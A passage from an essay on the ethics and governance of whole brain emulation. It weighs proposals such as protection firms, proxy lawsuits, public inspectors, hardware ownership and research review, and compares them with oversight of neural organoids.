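Chomanski distrusts the obvious institutions for the same reason. Interest groups could take over a body that licensed emulation makers. He cites studies that found no effect on children's wellbeing from mandatory reporting and child-protection investigations. Democratic control would require voters to study difficult rules about beings many of them don't care about.

He suggests letting emulations buy protection. If they could earn money, firms would compete to guard them, and an emulation with a bad guard could switch to a better one. They might also choose their citizenship, so that states competed for their taxes. Firms and states would then have a financial reason to look for poorly protected emulations.

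This could work for an emulation with savings and a telephone. But if wages fell close to running costs, as Hanson expects, the poorest emulations would have little left to spend on protection. The firms would also employ people as imperfect as those in government, and a company could offer a guard more money to look away than the emulation could pay for protection.

An instance of version A in a secret laboratory has no income, doesn't know where it is and lasts only eight hours, so it can't hire a protection firm. Chomanski answers that secrecy would be a problem for any system and that secret projects need staff who might talk. He adds that protection firms would have a reason to develop ways to find hidden laboratories, perhaps by monitoring energy use. The point about staff is the strongest, since energy monitoring can't distinguish version A from payroll software in the same building.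 A firm might still search if it could keep a share of the $23.8 million in back pay, but only where a court would let an instance own its wages.

For emulations too simple to hire protectors even after exposure, Chomanski proposes letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. Those people might be tempted to hope for abuse, so he adds that insurers could emerge to limit false or opportunistic claims. Version B would need someone to sue for it in this way, but that person would have to prove in court that someone had harmed version B, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

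Bostrom and Shulman prefer a public authority, something like child-protection services for digital minds, with the power to look inside private computers. To protect the owners' privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind that reported any crime and then erased its memory of the visit. If the inspector were an emulation, erasing its memory would be a reset, so the service would need its free consent. Bostrom and Shulman concede that encryption could make some things easier to hide.

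#### Owning the machine

Sandberg proposed that emulations should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, because it is in a sense their body. In the passage that Chomanski quotes, he also calls for strict privacy rules and suggests that encryption or tamper-resistant machines might help. Such protection would address the worst of version A's dependence on the company, which could no longer switch it off at will.

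Chomanski objects that ordinary, fallible people would have to enforce these rights too. That is true of every right, including a tenant's right to her flat, which still protects her better than her landlord's goodwill would. A bigger problem is that the law would have to recognise version A as an owner. A trust might get round this. American states allow people to leave money in trust for a pet, which can't own anything, and a trustee could perhaps hold a computer for version A in the same way. But none of this helps a captive emulation until someone discovers it, and the encryption that protects free emulations from thieves would also stop inspectors from finding captive ones.

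#### Research oversight

Committees review experiments on people and many animals, but Basl notes that nobody has a similar duty to protect conscious beings that researchers create. He argues for a presumption against creating them, which researchers can overcome by showing that they are very unlikely to make such a being, or by committing to find out what it needs. Some research might also be valuable enough to justify harming its subjects, though a Kantian would accept this far less readily than a utilitarian.

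Version A would fail any honest review, but a committee reviews only what researchers send it, and the company would send nothing. Chomanski adds that there is little solid evidence that review boards protect even human subjects well. That doesn't mean the boards fail, since there is no agreed way to measure their success.

The Carboncopies Foundation has begun work on principles specifically for brain emulation. Its *Ethics Framework* covers identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight, and the foundation insists that people must answer such questions before the technology matures. Its ethics team invites the public to register concerns through an online form on the page *Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation*. A worried technician could use the form, but the foundation has no power to enter a laboratory or punish anyone.

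#### The nearest living case

Researchers already make human brain tissue whose moral status is uncertain. They grow neural organoids, which are small clumps of this tissue, from stem cells. The larger ones contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain. In November 2025, scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and journalists met in California to discuss how to oversee this work. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* records their proposals.

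They thought today's organoids were unlikely to be conscious, partly because organoids lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that seem essential to consciousness in mammals. But some noted that scientists increasingly regard bees as possibly sentient. They suggested comparing organoids with simple animals, watching for signs such as sustained rhythms of activity, and deciding in advance what combination of size, complexity and function should trigger an ethical review. Under the main professional guidelines, scientists working on organoids in a dish only have to report the work, however complex the tissue. One group pointed out that nobody knows how much of this research is happening, because there is no central register.

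These triggers would suit version B. If it included the cerebellum, it would have tens of thousands of times as many neurons as the largest organoids. It would also deserve more caution than an organoid of the same size, because its regions come from an adult brain that used them to see.

The participants also discussed what to tell people who donate cells. Some donors might accept medical research but object to "biocomputing", which uses living neurons as computer hardware. Others might fear that an organoid would keep some of their memories. That is scientifically implausible for tissue grown from stem cells, but an emulation is meant to keep a person's memories. The engineer therefore deserved far more than the warning that organoid donors may deserve.

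Most of the working groups at the Asilomar Conference wanted flexible guidance rather than binding rules, and several suggested that journals and funders could encourage scientists to follow it. This may be enough for university researchers, who need publications and grants, but a company that sells circuits and hides how it gets them needs neither. To constrain such a company, a state would have to make forced uploading a crime and protect and reward the technicians who report it, since they may be the only people outside management who know that version A exists.
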